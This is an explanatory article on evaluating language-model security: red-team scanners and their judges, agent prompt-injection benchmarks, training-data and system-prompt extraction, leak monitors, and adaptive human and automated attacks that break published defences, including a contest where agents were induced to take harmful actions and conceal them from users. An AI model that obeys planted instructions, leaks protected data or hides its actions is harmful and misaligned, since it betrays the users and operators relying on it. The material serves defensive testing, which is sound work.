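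Much of the disagreement must come from the attacks, which differ in number and kind. In the comparison's code generation category, garak reported a success rate of 65% for GPT-4o and CyberSecEval reported 19.5%. But garak's prompts asked for malware, whereas CyberSecEval mainly tested whether the model would write code with security flaws.

Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found errors in every scanner's judge, with garak's error rate reaching 37% in the worst case. The two scanners that used models as judges were more reliable overall. But when one target refused and then gave the harmful information anyway, PyRIT's judge recorded a refusal because part of the reply was a refusal. Giskard marked a plain refusal as a failure because it didn't give users a reporting mechanism, which was never a requirement. One of garak's detectors missed a success because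 the reply lacked a colon that the detector looks for.

All four tools have changed since Brokman and colleagues tested them. The study used version 0.9 of garak and a development version of PyRIT, so its figures are a poor guide to what either tool would report now.

### The same replies with a different judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines the judge's contribution to the problem separately. The group, which overlaps with Brokman's, used garak 0.13.2 to send attacks from 25 categories to GPT-5-mini, Command A and Mistral Small. Garak's default detector and Grok-4.1, which was given general instructions on what counts as a successful attack, each judged all of the about 23,000 replies.

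The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. The disagreement was 97% for prompts meant to make a model support false claims and 1.3% for prompts meant to make it complete an offensive word.

To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in those 22 categories without showing it the earlier verdicts. Its verdicts matched those of garak's default detectors 72% of the time and Grok's 89% of the time. On requests for malware, the rates were 21% and 95%. The default detectors did better than Grok in four categories, including the replay of training data, where a text search can check whether a reply reproduces a known passage. Replacing the few worst detectors with Grok raised overall agreement to about 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan.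 Replacing all of them added $5.25.

GPT-5.2's verdicts can be wrong, and it may have agreed with Grok partly because both had similar general instructions. Erez and colleagues checked it against 200 replies labelled by one of the researchers, and it matched 93% of the labels. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted a success that the researcher did not. That is enough to show that many default detectors do badly, but the exact percentages are less reliable. On false claims, garak's detector agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time. Random errors can't produce a figure that low, so the detector must either use a different definition of success or give nearly every reply the same wrong verdict.

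### Test sets for agents

A scanner that reads only the agent's replies would miss the theft of the contract, because the agent sends the contract out through a tool call. AgentDojo, a test set that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, checks what the agent did. It gives the agent tools to use in a simulated setting, such as an office with email, a calendar and files.

Each attack test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the morning's messages, one of which contains a planted instruction to send a file to a stranger. When the agent finishes, code checks the simulated office to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the planted instruction. The code cannot detect damage that nobody wrote a check for.

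AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes user tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the planted instruction succeeds. These made-up results show why all three are necessary:

| Agent | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, under attack | Planted instruction carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Weak agent | 30% | 28% | 5% |
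| Agent that refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent that refuses everything has a perfect security score but is useless. Attacks succeed against the weak agent a quarter as often as against the capable one, but that may be because it is too incompetent to carry out the attacker's instruction, since it also fails at most of the user's. A defence that lowers the attack success rate has to keep the rate of completed user tasks high. An agent can also complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, for example by writing a good summary and also sending the file.

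InjecAgent, another test set from 2024, covers a wide range of tools with a simpler set-up. It gives the agent a ready-made tool result containing a planted instruction and checks whether the agent calls the tool the attacker wants. It separates direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, from data theft, in which the agent must fetch private data and then send it out.

WASP (2025) tests web-browsing agents on working websites modelled on real ones. The attacker can only do what an ordinary user of the site could do, such as post a comment. WASP separately scores whether the agent starts to follow the planted instruction and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that often starts to follow the instruction but rarely achieves the goal is protected mostly by its lack of skill, so this protection will shrink as agents improve, even if they are no easier to mislead.

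### Repeating a test after a change

Fixed test sets are most useful for checking whether an update made a system worse, because an operator can run the same attacks on both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt.

Suppose 12 of 200 prompts succeed against the old version and 20 against the new one, with one reply per prompt. If the two sets of prompts were unrelated, a rise from 6% to 10% could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.14$). But suppose the log shows that nine prompts newly succeed and only one has stopped succeeding. If the update had made no difference, each of those ten changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time:

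$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} \approx 0.02.$$

The log also identifies the nine prompts, so a developer can investigate them. A conversation that a second model improvises offers no such pairing.

The comparison is valid only if the test stays the same. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page, which explains how to reduce a scan to one number, warns that garak scores are not stable over time and that a newer version will most likely give the same target a worse score. The program prints a checksum to show when two scores are not comparable. Relative scores also change whenever the project updates its reference models. An operator who wants to track scores over a long period therefore has to keep using an old version of the scanner, with its old attacks.

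### How fixed test sets age

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time. Derczynski and colleagues expect security tests to lose their value faster than ordinary language benchmarks, because attackers look for new methods while defenders work to score well on known ones. A developer can train a model on published attack texts, either deliberately or by accident when the texts are included in data collected from the web. The model may then recognise those texts without becoming harder to attack in other ways.

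Testing with new attacks of the same kinds can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the published attacks succeed 30 times in 200 against last year's model and 6 times in 200 against this year's. Suppose also that newly written attacks succeed about as often as the published ones against last year's model, and still succeed 28 times in 200 against this year's. The improvement is then almost entirely confined to the published attacks, but a tester who has only those would report that the success rate fell by four fifths. The same applies to a monitor placed in front of the model, since its makers can train it on the published attacks.

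Adding more stored attacks doesn't fully solve this. Derczynski and colleagues write that following a set plan makes an audit brittle and covers only part of what a person could type. A category in a report can also contain very few attacks. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak to compare reasoning models with other models on 35 attack variants, sampling each three times per model. The variants fell into seven categories, one of which, adversarial suffixes, contained a single variant. AgentDojo has a related weakness if a tester uses only its supplied wordings, because attackers who revise the planted instruction after each failure succeed far more often on the same tasks.

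### The application is not the bare model

Scanning a model by name can also miss defences and risks in the product built on it. By default, garak's configuration uses a one-line placeholder as the system prompt. The firm's email assistant has its own instructions, a mailbox, a file store and perhaps a monitor. The monitor may stop attacks that work on the bare model, and the file store adds data that an attacker could steal.

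What counts as a failure also depends on the application. Derczynski and colleagues argue that an attack can exist only relative to what the application's builder intended. Writing code that imitates malware is a failure for a shop's chatbot, but a security company may have built its assistant to write such code for its own tests.

The firm should therefore scan a test copy of the whole assistant both with and without the monitor, so that good results from the monitor don't hide a weak model. For the contract, the firm needs tests built like AgentDojo's, with its own tools, typical employee requests and a check on the outbox. If a scan of the whole assistant finds a hit and the tester confirms it by hand, anyone who copies the public text that caused it could get the same result.

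## Tests and monitors for data leakage

A leakage test has an advantage over a jailbreak test because there is an original text to compare the output with. Few people outside the developer can see a model's training set, but the operator has the hidden instructions and retrieved documents. To check whether an agent has sent data out, the tester can look in the outbox of a dummy account, as AgentDojo does.

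### Planted canaries

A developer can test how readily a model memorises secrets by planting some in its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) called these planted secrets canaries in *The Secret Sharer*. In one experiment, they completed the sentence "The random number is" with nine random digits and added it to the training text. After training, they ranked every possible completion by the probability the model assigned to it. If the model had not memorised the planted number, that number's rank would be random.

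They summarise the result as the canary's exposure, measured in bits:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary}).$$

Suppose there are $2^{20}$ candidates, about a million, and the canary ranks fourth. Its exposure is $20 - 2 = 18$ bits out of a possible 20. A canary that the model had not memorised would rank fourth or better about once in 262,000 tests ($2^{18}$), and its median exposure would be 1 bit.

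An exposure value in bits means little without the size of the candidate set. If the canary is eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, the maximum exposure is 144 bits, and a canary with 18 bits is far from the top of the list. The tester cannot rank a set that large in full, so she has to rank the canary against a sample. If none of 10,000 sampled candidates is more probable than the canary, she can be 95% confident only that its exposure is above about 11.7 bits. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolated.

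A secret can rank first among the candidates and still never be shown to a user. In the nine-digit experiment, the canary ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. But the canary began with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0, so choosing the most probable digit at each step would not have produced it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in the data used to fine-tune a model, therefore measures recovery separately from exposure. Its exposure scores can detect slight memorisation even when the generated replies show none.

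The developer can plant some canaries more often than others to see how many copies the model needs before it memorises one. Carlini and colleagues did this with Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. They inserted random word sequences between 1 and 10,000 times in a training run of a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Those inserted 10,000 times reached only 10 bits, which put them in the top thousandth of candidates but was far too low for the group's extraction methods to recover them. A much smaller translation model, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, fully memorised a canary after four insertions.

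A developer can't reliably detect memorisation from ordinary accuracy figures. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorised the canary far more strongly than the other. Stopping training early didn't prevent memorisation. Only differentially private training eliminated it. This method limits the influence of any single example and adds noise, and it made the models somewhat less useful.

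Only someone who controls training can run this test. It measures how a training process treats random secrets, but doesn't show whether anyone can extract a particular customer's phone number from the finished model.

### Counting extraction over many tries

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini and others, 2021) looked for real training text in GPT-2's output by sampling long texts and picking out the ones the model had probably memorised. Researchers now usually start from known training text. They take a passage of 100 tokens from the training set, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Most take the model's most likely token at every step, so each passage gets one try and a yes-or-no result.

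*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of memorised text that a one-try test misses. The open model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a memorised ending but ranked the correct 37th token second, so the test recorded a failure. With the random sampling that products commonly use, the model produced the complete ending 16.2% of the time.

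Hayes and colleagues count a passage as extractable if $n$ tries produce it at least once with probability $p$ or more. If one try succeeds with probability $p_z$, the repeated-tries formula gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

The Pythia passage needs 14 tries for a 90% chance of appearing at least once. A phone number that comes out once in 10,000 replies would need about 1,050 tries for a 10% chance. That may be too great a risk for personal data, because an attacker can check a phone number by calling it. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate $p_z$, the chance of producing the text in one try, without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

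The one-try test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data, from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. They could go no higher because the sampler chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the models could never produce an email that needed a less likely token.

The one-try rate can also overstate how much an ordinary user would extract. Pythia 2.8B had a one-try rate of 1.3%, but it took more than 17 tries to reach that rate when an email counted only if the chance of extracting it was at least 50%. The ranking of models can also change. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the one-try test, but less at every number of tries when Hayes and colleagues used the same $p$ for both.

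A model might produce a passage by luck if it has enough tries, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the test with emails that were not in the training data. Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing 4.4% of the training emails within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails, so most of the extracted text was memorised.

This kind of test prompts the model with the true beginning of each passage, which an outsider may not have. It is therefore a more direct measure of what the model has memorised than of what an outsider could extract.

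*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the same count to models that fill in tokens over a series of steps, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies it to books.

### Extracting books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test this way. They tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, their makers filter their output and train them to refuse some requests, and outsiders usually can't see the token probabilities or the training set.

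In 2023 Milad Nasr and others used a simple, repetitive jailbreak to get ChatGPT to reproduce some of its training text. They didn't have OpenAI's training set, so they compared ChatGPT's output with a large collection of text that had probably been in the set, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. In August and September 2025, they gave the models the opening words of a book and asked for the rest. Two models refused, so the researchers randomly varied the request until a version worked. Once a model had continued the opening roughly correctly, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

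To score the result, they looked for runs of words that matched the book, joined runs separated by only a few differing words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the share of the book's words in the remaining passages. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Variations tried before one worked | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
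|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | not needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. As a control, the researchers used a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

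Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and reported the run that recovered the most text. Each figure in the table is therefore a minimum for what can be extracted from that model, and the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they leak. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and extraction stopped when the model refused to continue after the first chapter. It may have memorised more, and it sometimes complied with a request identical to one it had refused earlier.

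Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

### When memorised text is a privacy harm

A model that reproduces Harry Potter may infringe copyright, but it does not reveal private information. Memorised text can also be a stock phrase that appears on thousands of websites. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their rates count harmless phrases together with personal data, and recommend measuring personal data separately.

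An extraction rate of 3% could mean no privacy harm or a great deal of it. The tester has to read the extracted text and check whether it concerns an identifiable person, is correct, and was already public. A phone number alone is too short to register as a 50-token match, and a model can invent one that looks real, so the tester needs the training record or another way to verify it.

Word-for-word tests also miss some privacy harms. If a model learned from a private message that someone is ill and reveals this in its own words, the extraction rate stays at zero. Similarly, in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 retold the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events but scored 0% because no passage was long enough and close enough to the original to count.

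### Hidden instructions and retrieved documents

An operator who suspects that a reply leaks the system prompt can compare the two texts. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) score the reply by recall. They find the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between, and divide its length by the length of the system prompt. If the system prompt has 200 words and the reply contains 120 of them in order, recall is 0.6. They count a recall of 0.5 or more as a leak.

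This score is too low when the model paraphrases. Suppose the hidden rule is "Never offer a refund above £50 without a manager's approval" and the chatbot tells a customer, "Refunds over £50 need sign-off from a manager." The customer now knows the rule, but the reply repeats only two of its ten words in order, so recall is 0.2. A translation could score zero. To catch such leaks, a person or a model has to judge whether the reply reveals the rule's meaning, and that judge will also make errors.

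Recall can also be above zero without a leak, because any two English texts share common words. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, replies to harmless questions had an average recall of 0.18, compared with 0.53 for replies to attacks. A tester should therefore measure recall on harmless questions before choosing a cut-off.

Testers can take attacks from existing collections. Zhang and colleagues took 44 attack templates from Raccoon, a test set for extracting system prompts, and 39 from *LeakDojo* (2026), the same group's framework for testing leaks from document stores. Some are direct requests for the hidden text, and others disguise the request as a harmless task such as reformatting or translation. *LeakDojo* lets testers vary the model, the documents and the retrieval method. It found that models which follow instructions better tend to have a higher risk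 of leakage. This is only a correlation, but the reason may be that an extraction attack is itself an instruction.

With a document store, the tester also has to decide whether to measure the recovered text as a share of the retrieved passages or of the whole store. If the store holds 1,000 passages and the application retrieves five for each question, a reply that copies all five has leaked 100% of the retrieved passages and 0.5% of the store. Copying the whole store would take at least 200 questions, and more in practice because different questions retrieve some of the same passages. The share of retrieved passages is more useful for judging one reply, and the share of the store is more useful for judging how much a persistent attacker could take.

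Tests of replies also don't cover every way an attacker can get data from the document store. Chen and colleagues describe attacks that recover sensitive information from embeddings, the lists of numbers that the application uses to search its documents.

An outside tester usually doesn't have the original system prompt. If a commercial assistant prints what looks like one, she can't calculate recall, and the model may have made the text up. She can try several differently worded attacks in separate sessions and compare the results. A long passage that comes out identical each time is probably real, because invented details would tend to vary. But a model can repeat the same invention, and matching results don't show how much of the prompt is missing.

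If a product lets customers write their own instructions, a tester can build a second assistant with a known system prompt and run the same attacks on it as on the original target. She can then measure how often the attacks recover real text from the prompt and how often the model makes text up. The result applies to the original target only if both assistants have the same model and defences.

### Scanning what a live system sends out

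Once the system is in use, a monitor can search its output for text that looks like personal data or a secret. Email addresses, payment card numbers and many access keys follow fixed patterns, so a short program can find them quickly and with little computation. Some patterns allow a further check. For example, the last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, which rules out nine in ten random numbers of the right length. If a shop's chatbot gave out 5,000 sixteen-digit order numbers a day, about 500 would still pass as card numbers.

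A pattern also doesn't show whose data it is. An employee who asks the email assistant for a colleague's phone number should get it. To distinguish this from a leak, the monitor would need the requester's identity and permissions.

To detect leaks of a particular text, an operator can insert a random marker string into the system prompt or a confidential document and search for that string in everything the system sends out. With 12 random letters and digits, a coincidental match is practically impossible, so a hit means that the string left the system. If every document has a different string, the hit also identifies the document. Marker strings are similar to canaries in training data, but the operator can insert them without retraining the model and needs no ranking to interpret the result.

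A marker in the firm's contract would have caught the theft through the email assistant if the monitor had searched outgoing attachments as well as replies. It would also have raised an alert when an employee sent the contract to the firm's lawyer. If the monitor finds no marker, information from the contract may still have leaked, because a reply can reveal the price and the termination date without including the marker.

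Scanners that search for patterns or markers match particular characters, so they can miss information that a model has paraphrased, translated or encoded, even though the recipient can still recover the meaning. Scanners can decode some common encodings before they search, but not every encoding a model can write.

Leaks spread over many replies are hard to detect because each reply reveals little. If a 400-word system prompt comes out 20 words at a time, no reply contains more than 5% of it. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit code, and none has to contain a digit. A monitor would have to add up what each user has learned across replies, and its total would be incomplete if the user switched accounts.

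### Detecting the request before the reply

A monitor can also look for signs that the model is about to leak. Zhang and colleagues add a fixed sentence, which they call a gauge, after the user's request. It is worded as the model's announcement that it will give its system prompt or the retrieved documents, but the model doesn't generate it and the user never sees it. The monitor reads the probability the model assigns to each token of the gauge, given all the preceding text, and a very small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score. The announcement should be more probable after an extraction attack than after an ordinary question.

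The researchers tested the gauge on 11 open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used 212 system prompts and 950 sets of retrieved passages, and held out 30% of the attack templates and some of the protected texts for testing. When both the attack and the protected text were new, an attack received a higher score than a harmless request at least 94% of the time on every model. At a false positive rate of 5%, the gauge detected between 87.1% and 96.6% of attacks on system prompts, depending on the model, and between 94.6% and 99.8% of attacks on retrieved passages.

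Zhang and colleagues also tried the first 20 tokens of the protected text as the gauge. This worked less well than the general announcement and depended more on the exact wording. When they translated the system prompts into Japanese but kept the English gauge, the share of correctly ordered pairs on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 92% to 65%. With the general announcement, the share stayed at about 98%.

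The gauge doesn't search the output, so it can detect requests for a paraphrase or a translation. It was less reliable at this when trained only on requests for the exact text. With that training, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average for new requests for the meaning alone, but only 78% to 80% on three of the models.

These detection rates count requests that the researchers labelled as attacks, whether or not anything leaked. The harmless requests were mostly ordinary factual questions, which are easy to tell apart from attacks. When an unrelated sentence about a weekend trip replaced the gauge, it still ordered 64% to 83% of pairs correctly on the nine models tested with it. Some of the gauge's success therefore comes from general differences between the two sets of requests.

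There is also evidence that the risk score is related to leaking itself. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity during attacks that caused leaks with its activity during attacks that failed. Shifting the activity towards the leaking pattern generally raised both the risk score and the amount of leaked text, and shifting it the other way lowered both.

A harder version of the test used 550 harmless requests written to resemble attacks, such as a request to repeat a pasted email word for word. The gauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of them on Llama-3.1-8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2. A differently worded gauge, which describes what the user is asking for, flagged 8.9% and 9.6%, respectively, and detected more of the attacks on both models. An email assistant routinely receives requests like these, so its operator should expect a false positive rate closer to these figures than to one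 measured on factual questions.

The gauge added about 10 milliseconds per request on Llama-3.1-8B. It requires a server that returns the probabilities the model assigns to its input. Common software for running open models does this, but a firm that rents a commercial model may not have access to these probabilities. When an attacker with full access optimised against the gauge, the share of successful leaks it caught fell from 78% to 8%. A pair of gauges still caught 76% when the attacker targeted both.

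## Tests by attackers who adapt, automated and human

Like the gauge, other defences can fail once an attacker works specifically against them. Suppose the firm puts a filter in front of its email assistant, and the filter stops 98 of 100 published attack emails. That result applies only to attackers who don't adapt their emails to the filter. A thief can open his own account with the same product, send himself hostile emails, and reword the ones that fail until one works.

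Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, an assumption that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues argue that people who defend language models have neglected this assumption. Most of these defenders test a new defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they don't adjust to the defence. Researchers working on image classifiers had already found that simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

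Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker has information about the defence's design. The defence MELON detects injections by running the model twice. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, an automated attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios when given no information about MELON and in 95% when given a full description of it.

### Twelve published defences

All the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the best, and uses them to improve the next batch. Four families of attacker do this in different ways:

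- Gradient attackers use full access to the model to calculate which changes to the text would make the harmful output more likely.
- Reinforcement learning attackers are language models that receive a score for each attempt. Training then adjusts their parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
- Search attackers keep a pool of candidate texts. One language model rewrites them after seeing how the target responded, and another scores the results from 1 to 10.
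- Human attackers read the responses and try their own ideas.

The researchers tested 12 defences, each against the attackers they expected to do best. Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter text with a separate classifier, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the teams that built these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still failed in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

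Results for two of the prompt-based defences depend heavily on the choice of test. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated office with planted instructions. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of AgentDojo's stored attack, and the second is the share of scenarios in which the search attacker succeeded within 800 queries.

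| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |

The largest difference in attack success rate, from 1% to 99%, was on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, the stored attack's success rate was never close to zero.

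Search succeeded in 100% of scenarios on Gemini without a defence and in 99% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting gave Gemini almost no protection against this attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. GPT-5 Mini is an exception, as Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%, which looks too large a drop to be chance. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would also bring high success rates on this model, but they didn't test that.

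Their results exclude systems in which the model plans its actions before it reads any outside content, because in most of their scenarios a planted instruction could not have changed the plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Such systems can do fewer tasks, because an assistant that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't plan everything in advance.

Automated attackers can also produce misleading results because they maximise whatever score they receive. One scored highly by getting the target to echo a repetitive string, which proved nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

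The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that people and the search attacker both tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search attacker had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

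The share of human submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 28.8% with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting, but Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Participants decided what to submit and how often, and some may have reused a solution from one version of the task on the other.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result some months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences against indirect injection and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

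### How much of the gain comes from adapting

The jump from 1% to 99% could come from learning or just from repetition, since the stored attack had one wording and the search attacker had up to 800 tries. When the search attacker succeeded against Spotlighting, it typically needed 14 queries on Gemini and 37 on Meta SecAlign. To measure how much of its success came from learning, a tester would have to give the same number of tries to an attacker that doesn't learn.

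Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran this comparison in *Adaptive Adversaries*. In their main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as guarding a password or deciding whether to accept a scientific paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all the earlier responses. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds, like an email assistant that opens a new session for every message. Each pair of models played each scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests.

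In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. With a 1% chance of success per round, 15 independent rounds would produce a success in up to 14% of contests, not far below Gemini's 16.8%. For Opus and GPT-5.4, zero successes in 315 first rounds is still consistent with a first-round success rate of nearly 1%.

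The stronger evidence comes from a smaller experiment on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one that could not see them succeeded in 0 of 36 with the same number of tries, 15. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, so on these scenarios repeated tries helped little or not at all unless the attacker could learn from them.

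Jain and colleagues also varied whether the defender could remember earlier rounds. The attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each round, but in only 17 when it kept the conversation. That number fell to 8 when the attacker received instructions written for a continuing conversation. A model that can look back over the conversation may notice that someone keeps probing it, an advantage that an assistant lacks if it treats each email separately.

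The average failure rates hide large differences between tasks. Opus had the lowest overall rate, but it did worst of the three models in repeated tests of the password scenario, giving the password away in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. In the paper scenario, where the attacker pretends to have authority over the decision, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. The overall rate would therefore have been a poor guide for a firm choosing a model to guard passwords.

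A defence can also work on some tasks and not on others. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the model to prefer its original task to later text that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the paper scenario they fell from 13 of 45 to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45. An adaptive test can therefore show that a defence partly works, which a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would miss.

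The choice of attacking model also affects what a test finds. Against Gemini, the most productive attacker found 24 distinct successful inputs and all three together found 53, though in three times as many contests. Attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so people may find failures that no model tests for. The defenders in the main experiment had no tools, so they only produced text and never sent or deleted anything.

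### The Gray Swan competition

The largest recent body of evidence from human attackers targeting agents comes from a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks, attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or a shopping system in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

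In each scenario, a user gives the agent a harmless task, and the attacker controls part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker's email must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

The attack usually had to stay hidden as well, because most users read only an agent's final response and may miss an attack that leaves no sign there, even if the tool log records it. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. Each score had to exceed 7. Another 7 scenarios used only the program, and 2 used only the model. The researchers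 based the score threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not check it on this one.

Every model failed at least once. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by computer-use agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents did best because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, artificial scenarios may exaggerate the risk for the other two groups.

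The concealment requirement lowers all these rates. The results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 hid about 24% of its harmful actions, which implies that it took them in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for the firm with the stolen contract, because the contract has leaked even if the assistant's reply mentions sending it.

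The published totals can also produce very different percentages. Participants could try an attack in a chat, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it to the judges. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes:

$$\frac{8{,}648}{271{,}588} = 3.2\%, \qquad \frac{8{,}648}{67{,}634} = 12.8\%.$$

The 3.2% is a success rate per try, on the assumption that every chat that nobody submitted was a failure. The 12.8% depends heavily on how good participants were at recognising a success before they asked for a verdict, and would rise if they became choosier even if the models stayed the same. Neither percentage shows how many tasks an attacker could eventually break. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, or 35%. (The other four scenarios belonged to a preliminary round that the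 researchers left out of the main results.)

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Participants saw random false names for the models, most models had 130 to 160 participants each, and the ranking stayed fairly stable as attempts accumulated. But participants could choose where to spend their effort, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. General ability explained little of the ranking, since the correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was weak and could have been due to chance.

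### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and sent each one once to every model that could process it, including two that had not taken part. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open model. Attacks that had worked on a robust model were the most likely to work on others. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A tester therefore learns little about a strong commercial model if attacks collected on a weak open one all fail against it.

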